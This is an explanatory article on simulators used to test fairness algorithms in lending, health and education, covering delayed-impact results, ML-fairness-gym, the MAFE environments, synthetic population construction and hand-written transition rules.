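# Simulated Multi-Agent Environments for Testing Fairness Algorithms

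## Why fairness algorithms are tested in simulated societies

A simulated multi-agent environment for testing fairness algorithms is a computer program that simulates a population and several institutions, such as banks, hospitals or universities, that each use an algorithm to make decisions about people in it. After each round of decisions, the program updates the population. Some borrowers repay and some default, some patients recover, and some students drop out. Researchers run the program, which they call a simulator or an environment, for many rounds and compare how different groups fare. They use it to study algorithmic fairness, the field concerned with whether automated decisions leave people of one race, sex or region worse off than others, and how to correct this.

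Most research on algorithmic fairness doesn't use simulators. A researcher trains a model on historical records, holds back some of them as a test set, and compares the model's errors or approvals across groups. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) call this static fairness in their survey of the alternatives, *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, because it assumes the population and the system around it stay constant. The assumption is harmless for some tasks. Zemel's lecture slides *Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) give the example of image classification, where a prediction has no effect on the image. A loan decision, however, affects the applicant's finances and therefore their next request for credit.

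### Two criteria and a fixed dataset

Two static criteria recur throughout this literature. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants in each group. Equal opportunity requires it to approve the same share of the applicants in each group who would repay, known as the true positive rate.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for loans, and 80 of the first group and 40 of the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight approves only those 120 people. This satisfies equal opportunity, since every applicant who would repay gets a loan, but it violates demographic parity, since the approval rates are 80 and 40 per cent. The lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving 60 people from each group, starting with those who would repay. Then 20 of the 60 loans in group B go to people who will default, while 20 people in group A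 who would have repaid are refused. The true positive rate is 75 per cent in group A and 100 per cent in group B, which violates equal opportunity.

Checking either criterion takes a single table of applicants, decisions and outcomes. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, a post introducing Google's simulation software of that name, describes two defects of such a table. First, it records repayment or default only for people who were given a loan by an earlier lender. Second, the decisions affect later inputs. The 20 defaulters in group B, for example, will have worse credit scores when they apply again. A researcher who tries a new lending rule on the table can work out what it would have decided about each past applicant, but not who would be applying five years later or with what scores, because the data were collected under the rule in force at the time.

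The problem also affects the outcomes a model predicts. A judge may detain a defendant before trial to prevent a new offence, and a doctor may treat a patient to prevent a complication. In both cases, from *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022), acting on the prediction changes whether it comes true. The people the model is later used on then differ from those in its training data.

### One round of lending

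The best-known demonstration that a static criterion can backfire concerns credit. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a group's average credit score after a bank adopts each criterion. In their simulation a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default, and a rejected applicant's score stays where it was. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

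75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is zero at p = 2/3. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average from receiving a loan. Someone with a 50 per cent chance loses 37.5.

With these numbers, if the lender in the example above approves 60 members of group B, the 40 who repay gain 3,000 points in total and the 20 who default lose 3,000, so the group's average does not change. If the lender raises the quota to 70 in both groups, ten more people in group B default. Group B then loses 1,500 points overall, or 15 per member, while group A gains 52.5 per member, so group B falls further behind despite receiving more loans. The lender with perfect foresight, who made only 40 loans in group B, would have raised the group's average by 30 points.

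Liu and colleagues draw this relation as an outcome curve, with the share of the group the bank approves on the horizontal axis and the average change in score on the vertical. The curve rises while the bank adds borrowers whose chance of repaying exceeds two thirds. It then falls and eventually crosses zero, and beyond that point more lending does what the paper calls "active harm" to the group.

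A bank that only wants profit tends to stop lending well short of that point. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even on a borrower whose repayment probability p is 4/5; if a default costs ten times as much, it needs p = 10/11. Both figures are above two thirds, so the bank turns people away before lending starts to hurt them on average. Liu and colleagues prove this for any bank that is stricter than the borrowers' own interest requires. A fairness constraint can override the bank's caution. Under demographic parity the bank must approve both groups at the same rate, and since most of its profit comes from the larger group, it picks a rate close to the most profitable one for that group. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the more this common rate can lead the bank to approve members who are unlikely to repay.

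Liu and colleagues then ran the model on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, with Black borrowers making up 18 per cent of the population and white non-Hispanic borrowers the rest. When the loss from a default was four times the profit from a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity did not, and its effect was close to that of maximizing profit alone. When the loss was ten times the profit, neither criterion increased lending enough to cause harm. These results do not establish a general ranking of the two criteria, because they also found settings in which equal opportunity harms the disadvantaged group and demographic parity helps it. Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to approve fewer people from that group than it would with no constraint.

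The result on the Black group's scores depends partly on modelling choices. The score distribution and repayment rates came from data, but the gain of 75 points and the loss of 150 were assumed, and changing them can reverse the effect. With a penalty of 75 points, the break-even probability would be one half, and group B in the example would gain from its 70 loans. The result also depends on the assumption that a rejection leaves a score unchanged, although Liu and colleagues note that a refused credit application affects a score little compared with a default. They deliberately modelled only one round, reasoning that over longer periods the wider economy might mask the effect of the bank's decisions.

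Another model from the same year supports demographic parity. In Hu and Chen's simulated labour market, which Zemel summarises, workers decide how much to invest in education by weighing its cost against the wages they expect. Members of the disadvantaged group face higher costs, so they invest less, perform worse and acquire poorer reputations, which raises costs for those who come after them. Requiring employers to hire equally from both groups for temporary jobs breaks this cycle, and the equality carries over into permanent jobs. Demographic parity therefore helps the disadvantaged group in this model, although it hurts that group in the other. The two models make different assumptions about how a decision affects a person, and a test set contains no information about those effects.

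### Many rounds

Hu and Chen's cycle is a feedback loop, in which decisions change people or records and those changes affect later decisions. The standard example is policing. Gohar and colleagues cite work by Ensign and others in which a district that starts with more police produces more reported incidents, which then justify sending even more police. Feedback loops can also form when people stop using a system. In a model that Zemel describes, a service such as speech recognition works badly for a minority, so members of that group give up on it. They then make up a smaller share of its users, and there is even less reason to make the service work for them. Dankloff and colleagues, in *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, object that most studies of long-term fairness ignore such exits and assume that people keep applying whatever they think of the system.

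A simulator makes this kind of loop explicit by repeating three steps. In the lending case, the bank first observes an applicant's credit score and group. It then approves or rejects the applicant according to its policy, the rule that turns observations into decisions. Finally, if the loan is approved, the program randomly determines whether the applicant repays, using the repayment probability for their score, and moves the score up or down. The bank's next observation comes from this altered population, and the same applicant may ask for another loan later. One complete run is called an episode. Because the program keeps the whole history, a researcher can measure disparities (differences in outcome between groups) at any step or over the whole episode.

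ML-fairness-gym, which Google released in February 2020, packages this loop as reusable code. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) lists four environments in it: lending, college admissions, allocating attention among sites that need monitoring, and allocating vaccines during an epidemic. In *Fairness is not static* (2020), D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues used the software to simulate, over many steps, problems that others had analysed for a single step or with a fixed population.

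Their lending experiment extended the model of Liu and colleagues. A bank bound by equal opportunity sometimes applied a lower threshold to the disadvantaged group than a profit-maximising bank would. Over the simulation, that group received considerably more loans, but the gap in credit scores between the groups grew wider than under the profit-maximising bank. Liu and colleagues had shown that equal opportunity could lead to overlending, though it had not lowered the Black group's average score in their data. The disadvantaged group is worse off by credit scores but better off by access to credit, and Srinivasan leaves open which measure should count.

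The other result is that the bank equalised true positive rates at every step, yet the rates over the whole run were unequal. Suppose group 1 has 100 applicants who would repay in the first year and 20 in the second, while group 2 has 20 and then 100. The bank approves half of these applicants in each group in the first year and 80 per cent in the second, so it satisfies equal opportunity both times. Over the two years, however, it has approved 66 out of 120 in group 1, or 55 per cent, and 90 out of 120 in group 2, or 75 per cent. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, which can arise whenever the mix of applicants shifts between rounds, and a regulator who audited each year separately would not detect it.

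In the college admissions environment, applicants can deliberately improve their apparent qualifications, for instance by taking preparation courses, at a cost that varies between them. A college that raises its admission threshold to allow for inflated scores therefore shuts out applicants who could have met the old threshold honestly but cannot afford the courses. A one-step analysis treats the threshold as fixed, but over many rounds the college and its applicants keep adjusting to each other. The attention allocation environment has the same structure as the policing example. The decision-maker divides a limited number of inspections among sites and learns about incidents from the results, so past inspections influence where it looks next. D'Amour and colleagues concluded from all three problems that static or one-step analyses give an incomplete account of long-run consequences.

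Later work on lending agrees with Liu and colleagues. *FairSense* (2025) simulated lending, the scoring of patients for opioid risk, and predictive policing under many combinations of settings, and found that a profit-maximising lender reduced long-term unfairness more than a lender bound by equal opportunity did. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *FairSense* used the same credit dataset and took its rules for how the simulation changes over time from earlier studies of lending. A shared mistake about how borrowers respond would affect both results.

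### Why not try the policy on real people

A live trial would settle many of these questions without assuming rules for how conditions change. The first obstacle is that a bad policy can hurt people. Zemel calls deploying "fair" policies high-risk because one wrong assumption or badly chosen setting could hurt the users the policy was meant to help. In the lending case, the harm would be a default on someone's credit file.

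A trial with real borrowers would also be slow. In the TransUnion data, borrowers counted as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within the following 18 to 24 months. If each round had to wait for the outcomes of the last, five rounds would take seven and a half to ten years, and by then the economy would have changed for reasons unrelated to the bank. Both fairness criteria also generally require lending thresholds that differ by group, and Liu and colleagues observe that such thresholds may face legal challenges.

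Researchers can take a middle course between a trial and a simulation by estimating the effect of a new policy from records made under the old one. Zemel presents this as an attractive option, but it rests on causal assumptions that researchers often cannot test, especially in fairness problems. A simulator needs the same kind of assumptions, but its builder must at least write them down as code, where others can change one and rerun the program.

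### Several institutions at once

The word "agent" has two meanings in this literature. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its policy by trial and error, the agent is whatever makes the decisions. In ML-fairness-gym, for example, the bank is an agent and its customers are part of the environment. In agent-based modelling, an older tradition that social scientists have used to study epidemics and the spread of misinformation, the agents are usually the members of the population, and researchers study the patterns that arise from their behaviour. Calling the bank a "decision-maker" and the customer a "simulated person" helps avoid confusion. A multi-agent environment in the reinforcement learning sense has several decision-makers, regardless of how many simulated people it contains.

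Research on long-term fairness typically models a single decision-maker, such as one college, employer or bank. *Systemic Fairness* (2023) criticizes this and uses a loan market with two firms to separate the fairness of a firm from the fairness of the system. A system can be unfair even when each firm in it is fair. For example, suppose one bank approves 80 per cent of applicants from each group and another approves 20 per cent from each, so both satisfy demographic parity. If 80 out of 100 applicants from group A go to the first bank, but only 20 out of 100 from group B do, and the rest go to the second, group A gets 68 loans and group B gets 32. A model of either bank alone would miss this disparity, because it comes from who applies where.

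Some fairness questions involve institutions that compete for the same people. Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement*, study institutions that select from a common pool of applicants. They examine the hypothesis that a slight preference for an under-represented group now will draw more of its members into later pools. Each new pool depends on the earlier choices of all the institutions. *Fair Machine Learning under Partial Compliance* simulates a labour market in which some employers follow a form of demographic parity and the others hire by score alone, while applicants may prefer one kind of employer to the other. Testing whether adoption by a third of employers moves the market a third of the way towards the result of universal adoption requires a simulator with more than one employer.

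Institutions can also act on the same person one after another. Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025), in *MAFE*, give the example of a health system that treats everyone equally at diagnosis but still produces unequal results because some patients face barriers to follow-up care. In a simulator with one decision-maker, the algorithm might control the hospital while the insurer and the government are part of a fixed environment. The algorithm can then learn how the hospital should respond to high premiums, but researchers can't test whether lower premiums would help patients more than extra beds.

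MAFE (Multi-Agent Fair Environments) is an open-source set of three simulators that Lazri and colleagues built for developing and comparing fairness algorithms in systems with several decision-makers. Its formal definition extends a standard model in which each decision-maker sees only part of the situation. In the health environment, an insurer sets premiums, a hospital allocates beds, and a central planner divides public money among hospital infrastructure, public health programmes and insurance subsidies. The groups of interest are four geographic regions. In the loan environment, a lender's work is split among one decision-maker who approves or rejects applications, another who controls when approved borrowers receive their money, and a third who adjusts the repayment terms. The decision-makers in the education environment are a university admissions office, a university budget office,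 an employer who sets salaries, and a central planner who invests in education and equity programmes. The loan and education environments both compare a minority group with a majority group.

To show that the division into roles matters, Lazri and colleagues compared three setups in the loan environment. In the first, all three decision-makers followed fixed rules. A search found good settings for approvals and repayment terms, and approved borrowers received their money in random order. In the second, one decision-maker learned while the other two kept to their rules, and in the third, all three learned together. Joint learning scored highest on a measure that combined profit, approval and default rates, and disparities between groups. However, all three decision-makers were pursuing that same measure, as departments of one well-run bank might. Rival banks, or an insurer whose profits conflict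 with a hospital's aims, would be harder to model, and Lazri and colleagues leave such cases to future work.

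## Building the starting population from partial data

A simulation of a bank or hospital starts with a population of people to make decisions about. Their ages, incomes and credit scores usually come from real records, while the builder invents the rules for how these attributes later change. Researchers call such a simulator semi-synthetic. The builder chooses a dataset, handles its missing values, draws a sample from what remains, and adds variables the simulation needs but the dataset lacks. Any of these steps can change how much the groups differ before the first decision.

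### From records to simulated people

MAFE uses a different data source for each environment. For the loan environment, Lazri and colleagues took records of LendingClub, an American online lender, from the data-sharing site Kaggle. The other two environments start from surveys published by IPUMS, a data project at the University of Minnesota. The health environment uses the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey, and the education environment uses a survey on higher education. Lazri and colleagues report that both sets of responses date from 2014 to 2016.

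The dataset determines who can appear in the simulation. Croux, Jagtiani and colleagues (2020), in *Important Factors Determining Fintech Loan Default*, analysed 1,345,549 personal loans that LendingClub issued between 2008 and 2018, and found a default rate of about 20 per cent. Everyone in such data has already passed LendingClub's screening, so an applicant pool drawn from it includes none of the people LendingClub refused. In MAFE, the bank learns to approve nearly everyone, partly because the objective rewards a high approval rate. The result is also less surprising when a real lender has already approved the whole pool.

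The education environment has a similar problem. Its variables include college grade average, field of first degree and highest qualification, which only people who have been to college can have, yet MAFE treats these people as university applicants. Any initial gap between minority and majority applicants is therefore probably a gap among people who got in, and those whom poor schools or high fees kept out of college are missing.

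Surveys often interview disproportionately many people from small groups and attach a weight to each record to correct for this. If a builder ignores these weights when sampling records, the starting population will reflect the make-up of the survey instead of the country. MAFE's list of variables from the medical survey contains no such weight.

The last step is to add variables that no survey could contain. In the health environment, these include whether a person is waiting for a bed and how long they have been ill. Everyone starts an episode healthy and the queue for beds is empty, so deaths in the first few steps depend partly on how quickly the queue fills. The loan environment adds the time left on a loan and the current instalment, and the education environment adds how long a person has been at university.

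### Dropping incomplete records

For both surveys, Lazri and colleagues use complete-case filtering, which drops every response that lacks an answer to any question they use. This can remove many people even when each question has few missing answers. The health environment uses 20 survey variables besides the year. Suppose members of a large group leave each one blank 2 per cent of the time and members of a small group 5 per cent, independently from question to question. Then 0.98²⁰, or 67 per cent, of the large group's records would be complete on average, compared with 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, of the small group's. If the small group made up 200 of 1,000 respondents, it would make up about 72 of the roughly 606 who remain, and its share would fall from 20 per cent to 12.

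The people who remain may also differ from those whom filtering removes. Six of the 20 questions ask about a person's state of mind over the past 30 days, such as how often they felt hopeless or worthless. If people in poor mental health skip these questions more often, the simulated population will be healthier than the real one. If these people are also concentrated in one region, filtering will narrow the gap between regions that the simulator is meant to study.

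A missing value can carry information. According to LendingClub's *Select Auction Listings*, a description of the loan data it offers to investors, an empty value for length of employment means the borrower is not employed. Complete-case filtering on that field would remove everyone without a job. Another field counts the months since the borrower last fell behind on a debt. It is presumably blank for borrowers who never have, so filtering on it would remove the most reliable payers.

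The usual alternative is multiple imputation, which *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025) recommends for missing attributes. The builder fills each gap with a plausible value, based on people who gave similar answers to other questions, and repeats this to make several complete datasets with different guesses. Running the simulator on each dataset shows how much the results depend on those guesses. The method keeps everyone in the population, but it usually assumes that people who skipped a question would have answered it much as similar people did. That assumption may fail for questions about income or mental health.

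### A group label the loan data lack

To compare groups, a simulator needs a group label for every person. Both of MAFE's surveys record race, and the education survey also has a minority indicator. Lazri and colleagues list race among their LendingClub variables as well, but LendingClub does not appear to publish it. Its description of loan listings covers more than a hundred fields, none of which gives race, sex or age. The closest fields are the borrower's state, county, first three ZIP code digits and neighbourhood income level. R Documentation's *Lending Club data* lists many of the 145 variables in a 2018 extract, and race is not among those listed. Lazri and colleagues do not explain how they made the label.

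Other lending researchers have had to guess borrowers' race, because US lenders generally may not ask about it except for mortgages. The country's consumer finance regulator also estimates race from other information, as it explains in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity*. One common method combines how common a person's surname is among people of each race with the racial make-up of the area where the person lives. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) applied this method to about 300,000 borrowers from an online lending platform, gave each the most likely label, and kept the roughly 260,000 labelled Black, Hispanic or white. The public LendingClub fields don't include surnames, so only location is available for this method. *Crowd, Lending, Machine, and Bias* (2020) had the same problem with another lending dataset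 and built approximate groups from borrowers' occupations and locations, using the 2010 census.

Guessing race from location tends to shrink a disparity. Suppose 1,000 borrowers live in an area where 70 per cent belong to a minority, and another 1,000 live where 10 per cent do. In both areas, 20 per cent of minority borrowers default, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. A researcher who labels everyone as a member of the larger group in their area finds default rates of 17 and 11 per cent, a gap of 6 points instead of 10. If the researcher assigned labels at random, the expected gap would be zero, and any disparity in the simulator would come from a later step. A result about race in MAFE's loan environment is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the race labels were assigned.

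Mortgage data offer a way around the problem, but with drawbacks. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) uses records that US lenders must disclose, which give the race and sex of both approved and refused applicants but do not show whether borrowers repaid. It links these records to loans from Freddie Mac, a company that buys mortgages and publishes repayment data without race or sex. It matches them on five shared variables, including the interest rate, the unpaid balance and the first three ZIP digits. After it also excluded borrowers with no recorded sex, 9,195 records remained.

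### Why MAFE enlarges its disparities

MAFE also deliberately widens the gaps between groups. Lazri and colleagues fit regressions that turn a person's attributes into a score for health risk in one environment, loan qualification in another, and grades in the third. They then resample the data to move the groups' scores further apart, which they describe as a slight amplification to support fairness research.

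Resampling can widen the gap between regions without altering any records. If 20 of 100 people in a region are in poor health and the builder makes each of them twice as likely to be drawn as the others, they make up 40 out of every 120 draws, or 33 per cent. A larger gap is useful for testing because simulation results vary from run to run, and if two regions start almost equal, a method that reduces disparities can look the same as one that does nothing.

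Because the builders enlarged the starting gap, it no longer measures anything in the real population. If an algorithm halves the difference in mortality between MAFE's regions, it has halved this enlarged difference. Two algorithms might keep the same ranking on the original data, but the number of deaths they prevent could change. A researcher could check both by running the same algorithms on the population before resampling.

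### What totals leave open

Often no single dataset has all the attributes a simulator needs. A lender's file may lack race, for example, while the census office publishes how many people of each race live in a county. Builders combine such sources into a synthetic population, a group of invented people that matches the published figures for a real population. *Animarium* (2026), an Italian project's technical report, describes this as the usual starting point for agent-based models.

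A starting population can match the published totals and still get the disparity between groups backwards. Suppose a town has 100 residents, of whom 30 belong to a minority and 40 have a low income. Given only those totals, anywhere from 0 to 30 people could be both. If nobody is both, the low-income rate is zero in the minority and 57 per cent in the majority. If 30 people are both, the rates are 100 and 14 per cent.

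The standard way to choose among these possibilities is iterative proportional fitting, which Deming and Stephan introduced in 1940. It requires the totals and a seed table, usually drawn from a small sample of real people for whom both attributes are known. The builder scales each row of the seed table to match its total, then scales each column the same way. Scaling the columns throws the row totals off slightly, so the builder repeats both steps until the table stops changing.

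For example, a seed of 20 residents might have eight from the minority and 12 from the majority. Five of the eight and three of the 12 have a low income. The first step multiplies the minority row by 30/8 and the majority row by 70/12, so that the rows total 30 and 70. The low-income column then adds up to 36.25 instead of the target of 40, so the second step multiplies it by 40/36.25 and the higher-income column by 60/63.75.

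| Step | Minority, low income | Minority, higher income | Majority, low income | Majority, higher income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 5 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Match group totals | 18.75 | 11.25 | 17.50 | 52.50 |
| Match income totals | 20.69 | 10.59 | 19.31 | 49.41 |
| Match group totals again | 19.84 | 10.16 | 19.67 | 50.33 |
| Match income totals again | 20.09 | 10.07 | 19.91 | 49.93 |
| Final table | 20 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

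In the final table, 67 per cent of the minority and 29 per cent of the majority have a low income. The procedure corrected the seed's excess of minority members but kept its odds ratio, which measures the strength of the link between the two attributes. The odds ratio is (5 × 9)/(3 × 3) = 5 in the seed and (20 × 50)/(10 × 20) = 5 in the final table, because multiplying a whole row or column by one number cannot change it.

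Some builders have no seed. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* (2025), which polls simulated residents about data centres, starts from a table with the same number in every cell and uses only census totals. In the town above, this method gives 12 people who are both in the minority and on a low income, because 40 per cent of 30 is 12. The low-income rate is then 40 per cent in both groups, so the disparity disappears. The paper also uses a chi-square test to compare its simulated people with census distributions. This table and the one built from the seed would pass such a test against the two sets of totals equally well.

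The problem returns whenever a builder adds an attribute later. *What AI Speaks for Your Community* assigns marital status according to each person's sex, so marriage among the simulated women is unrelated to race or income, even if they are related in reality. A table that crosses two attributes is a better remedy where the census office publishes one. *A Simulation of Ageing and Care Accessibility in Italian Inner Areas* (2025) uses such joint totals to avoid treating related attributes as independent. In the example, a published count of low-income minority residents would give the needed number directly, without a seed.

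The totals can become hard to match as more attributes are added. *SocioVerse* (2025), a simulation in which language models play the people, fitted its population to totals for sex, race, age, ideology and party in each US state. The fitting procedure usually failed to converge, although 888 of the 918 totals came within 5 per cent of their targets.

### Small groups and rare combinations

In practice, the final table usually contains fractions of people, so the builder has to convert them into whole people. The Italian study gives each survey record a weight and draws records with replacement, so records with higher weights appear more often. In the town, the 20 low-income members of the minority all come from five respondents, each copied about four times, so if one respondent has unusually large debts, about four simulated people will have them too.

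With a seed this small, one answer out of 20 can also change the simulated disparity by more than a quarter. If one of those five respondents had reported a higher income, the odds ratio would have been 3 instead of 5. The fitted low-income rates would then be 59 and 32 per cent, and the gap between the groups would fall from 38 points to 27. The simulated population would still match every published total.

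Larger samples reduce this error, but least for the groups that fairness research often studies. In the 2018 Californian income data used by *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025), 62 per cent of people are white and 5 per cent are Black. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 620 white and 50 Black people. If half of each group had some attribute, the estimated rate would have a standard error (its typical sampling error) of 2 percentage points for white people and 7 for Black people. It would be 10 for Black women, assuming they are half of the 50. Fitting to census totals corrects the number of Black residents, but the simulator's assumptions about their incomes or health are still based on those 50 people.

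As attributes are added, the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the size of any survey. *The Fragility Of Synthetic Populations Over Time* (Darsel, Côme and colleagues, 2026) describes each person by eight attributes, including age, household size, occupation and number of cars. These have more than 17 million possible combinations, so most are absent from any sample. A combination with a count of zero in the seed stays at zero, because each step only multiplies the existing counts.

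Builders have several ways to deal with empty cells. *GenWorld* (2026), which simulates city residents, starts every combination of age and sex above zero. This keeps every combination possible, but the starting value is an assumption. Darsel and colleagues merge ages into 15-year bands because their sample has very few people over 100. The fitting then treats everyone within a band as interchangeable. They also test statistical models that learn the general pattern and generate people who are not in the sample. These models can restore rare but real combinations, but they can also produce impossible ones, such as a married toddler.

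### Old and narrow data

A starting population also reflects the period when its data were collected. The study of delayed impact by Liu and colleagues uses credit scores from 2003. Adult, for years a standard dataset in fairness research, is an extract from 1994 US census data and is usually used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Because $50,000 in 1994 was worth roughly $85,000 in 2018 prices, the group earning above the same threshold is now much larger and less prosperous.

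*Retiring Adult* (2021) proposed replacements for the Adult dataset built from the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the US Census Bureau. Its software, Folktables, offers prediction tasks on income, employment, public health insurance, moving house and travel time to work. The income task keeps Adult's $50,000 threshold so that it can stand in for that dataset. Folktables covers several years and every state, and researchers can define their own tasks. A simulator builder could therefore start the same lending model with Alabama's population and then with California's, and see whether the same policy performs better in both.

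Newer data can still be narrow. The income task includes only people aged 16 or over who worked at least one hour a week during the past year and earned at least $100, so a population drawn from it includes nobody who was out of work all year. The survey also contains no loan decisions or repayments. A builder who wants those has to invent them or take them from another source, which brings the matching problems already described.

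Updating an old population is difficult. Darsel and colleagues built populations from one year of data, compared them with data from later years, and found that the populations became steadily less accurate. Reweighting the old records to match the later year's totals worked best, but this method assumes that the builder knows the later total for every attribute, which is rarely true. More realistic methods brought limited gains. One of them copies and deletes people each year to match a few known totals, which can remove rare combinations of attributes.

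Even perfect totals would not update the links between attributes. Croux and colleagues cite earlier research that found the correlation between LendingClub's borrower ratings and standard credit scores fell from about 80 per cent for loans issued in 2007 to about 35 per cent for those issued in 2015. Reweighting the 2007 borrowers to match the 2015 totals would give the right number of people at each credit score and each rating, but would largely keep the 2007 link between the two.

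## Writing the rules by which people's circumstances change

A starting population describes people at one moment. To simulate how their circumstances change, a simulator also needs transition rules, which are formulas that calculate a person's next state from their present state and the decisions that affect them. Few datasets contain enough information to write these rules. For example, a credit file may indicate whether someone would repay a loan today, but not whether a refusal would lead them to clear their debts or fall further behind.

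*A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) models each decision as a treatment that a person does or does not receive, after which they may act in ways that change their qualifications. Measuring a treatment's effect requires following similar people who did and did not receive it. A single survey doesn't track people over time, and a lender's long-run records contain only what happened after the decision each applicant got. Builders of fairness simulators therefore write most transition rules by hand, as Liu and colleagues did for changes in credit score.

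### One snapshot, opposite forecasts

The choice of rule can reverse a study's conclusion about a fairness criterion. *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models an institution that repeatedly accepts or rejects people from two groups. A person's probability of being qualified in the next round depends on their group, whether they are qualified now and whether they were accepted, so each group has four such probabilities. Acceptance may give people resources that help them qualify (the paper's "leg-up" effect), or it may make them complacent (the "lack of motivation" effect).

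Suppose 50 of the 100 people in a group are qualified. Under a leg-up rule, accepted people might be qualified in the next round with probability 0.9 if they are qualified now and 0.5 if they are not. For rejected people, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.3. If the institution accepts everyone in each round, 45 + 25 = 70 people are qualified in the next round, and the number eventually levels off at about 83. If it rejects everyone, the number stays at 50. A lack-of-motivation rule could swap the two pairs of probabilities and fit the original snapshot equally well, but then rejecting everyone raises the number to 70 in the next round, while accepting everyone leaves it at 50.

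Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this for two groups whose scores reflect qualification equally well but whose transition probabilities differ. Demographic parity and equal opportunity both lead the institution to accept more of the disadvantaged group than it otherwise would. If the leg-up effect dominates, both criteria narrow the long-run gap in qualification or leave it unchanged. If lack of motivation dominates, they widen it or leave it unchanged. The proof assumes the population settles at a single long-run level of qualification.

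Zhang and colleagues then combined real credit scores with invented transition probabilities. They chose the leg-up case, citing studies in which training and good leadership among groups of borrowers improved repayment. Demographic parity generally brought the groups close to equality. The effect of equal opportunity depended on how often qualified people stayed qualified after being rejected. If they usually didn't, making acceptance more helpful to unqualified people widened the gap between the groups.

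Some rules never produce a stable outcome. A second experiment, on criminal records, simulated decisions about whether to jail someone. Among the sets of probabilities in which jail made reoffending less likely, 29 per cent produced a reoffending rate that kept swinging up and down. A high rate led to more jailing, which lowered the rate. The lower rate then led to less jailing, and the rate rose again. When jail made reoffending more likely, the rate always settled.

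### Falling ill in MAFE

In MAFE's health environment, data enter the transition rules at only one point. Lazri and colleagues fit a linear regression to the medical survey to turn a person's attributes into a health score from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. A healthy person's chance of falling ill in a given step is then

A(1 − insured) + (B/5) × health score,

where "insured" is 1 for someone with insurance and 0 for someone without. Lazri and colleagues set A and B by hand, both at 0.4. For a person with a score of 3, the second term is 0.08 × 3 = 0.24. That is the whole risk if the person has insurance. Without insurance, the first term adds 0.4 and the risk is 0.64.

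| Health score | Chance of illness, insured | Chance of illness, uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 8% | 48% |
| 3 | 24% | 64% |
| 5 (worst) | 40% | 80% |

Losing insurance raises the risk of illness as much as adding five points to the health score, and the scale spans only four points, so an uninsured person in the best possible health is more likely to fall ill than an insured person in the worst. The risks are also very high. Lazri and colleagues describe the insurance premium as monthly, and if a step is a month, an uninsured person with a score of 3 falls ill after about seven weeks on average.

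Their reason for the first term is that uninsured people miss out on early detection and regular treatment. This supports a positive value for A but doesn't determine its size, which can decide which policy works best. Suppose the central planner can either insure another 20 per cent of a region's people or improve everyone's health score by one point. With the chosen constants, including A = 0.4, each option cuts the illness rate by 8 percentage points. If A were 0.1, the insurance option would cut it by only 2 points, while the health programme would still cut it by 8. An algorithm could therefore learn to subsidise insurance under one value of A and to spend on prevention under the other.

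Users of MAFE can change the constants, but the published safeguard, which is to keep A + B/5 between 0 and 1, is too weak to guarantee a valid probability. An uninsured person with a score of 5 has a risk of A + B, so setting A to 0.5 and B to 1 passes the check but gives that person a 150 per cent chance of falling ill.

The regression has a different weakness because its coefficients only describe which people were healthier when the survey took place. When public health spending in MAFE changes an attribute such as a person's income or how often they feel hopeless, the regression uses those coefficients to convert the change into a new health score. If poor health lowers income, people with higher incomes will be healthier on average even if extra money does nothing for their health. The simulator would then overstate the health benefit of raising incomes.

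Another formula that isn't based on data, Q + Rσ(Vx + W), sets the chance that spending improves these attributes. Here x is the amount spent in a region and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. With the published constants (Q = 0.29, R = 0.4 and W = 4), the chance of improvement is 68 per cent if the planner spends nothing and 69 per cent if it spends without limit. Yet in Lazri and colleagues' test, unlimited public health investment significantly reduced mortality. A missing minus sign would explain the discrepancy, because the chance ranges from 30 to 69 per cent when W = −4. Anyone who rebuilt the environment from the printed values would get a society in which prevention has almost no effect.

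Recovery and death also follow assumed formulas. The chance that an illness ends in a given step falls from 81 per cent after one step to 36 per cent after five and 13 per cent after ten. Lazri and colleagues write that poor health and a long wait for a bed should also affect this chance, but both have a weight of zero in the published constants. Another formula determines whether an illness ends in recovery or death. As printed, it raises a negative number to powers that are usually fractional, which does not give a real number, so the software presumably uses something else. Whether a person accepts an offer of insurance also depends on an assumed formula.

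### Repaying a loan in MAFE

The loan environment rests partly on ordinary accounting. At each step, the simulator adds interest to the balance and subtracts the payment:

new balance = (1 + interest rate) × old balance − payment.

The requested instalment is the amount that would bring the balance to zero at the end of the term if the borrower kept paying in full. For a $10,000 loan at 1 per cent interest a month over 36 months, it is about $332. Calculating it requires no assumptions about the borrower's behaviour.

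MAFE calculates how much a borrower pays from their repayment propensity, the share of each instalment they tend to pay, and adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A linear regression trained on the LendingClub data predicts the propensity. Lazri and colleagues gave every past borrower who had not defaulted a label of 1. For the others, they divided the number of months the loan lasted by its full term, so someone who defaulted in month 30 of a 36-month loan has a label of 30/36, or 0.83.

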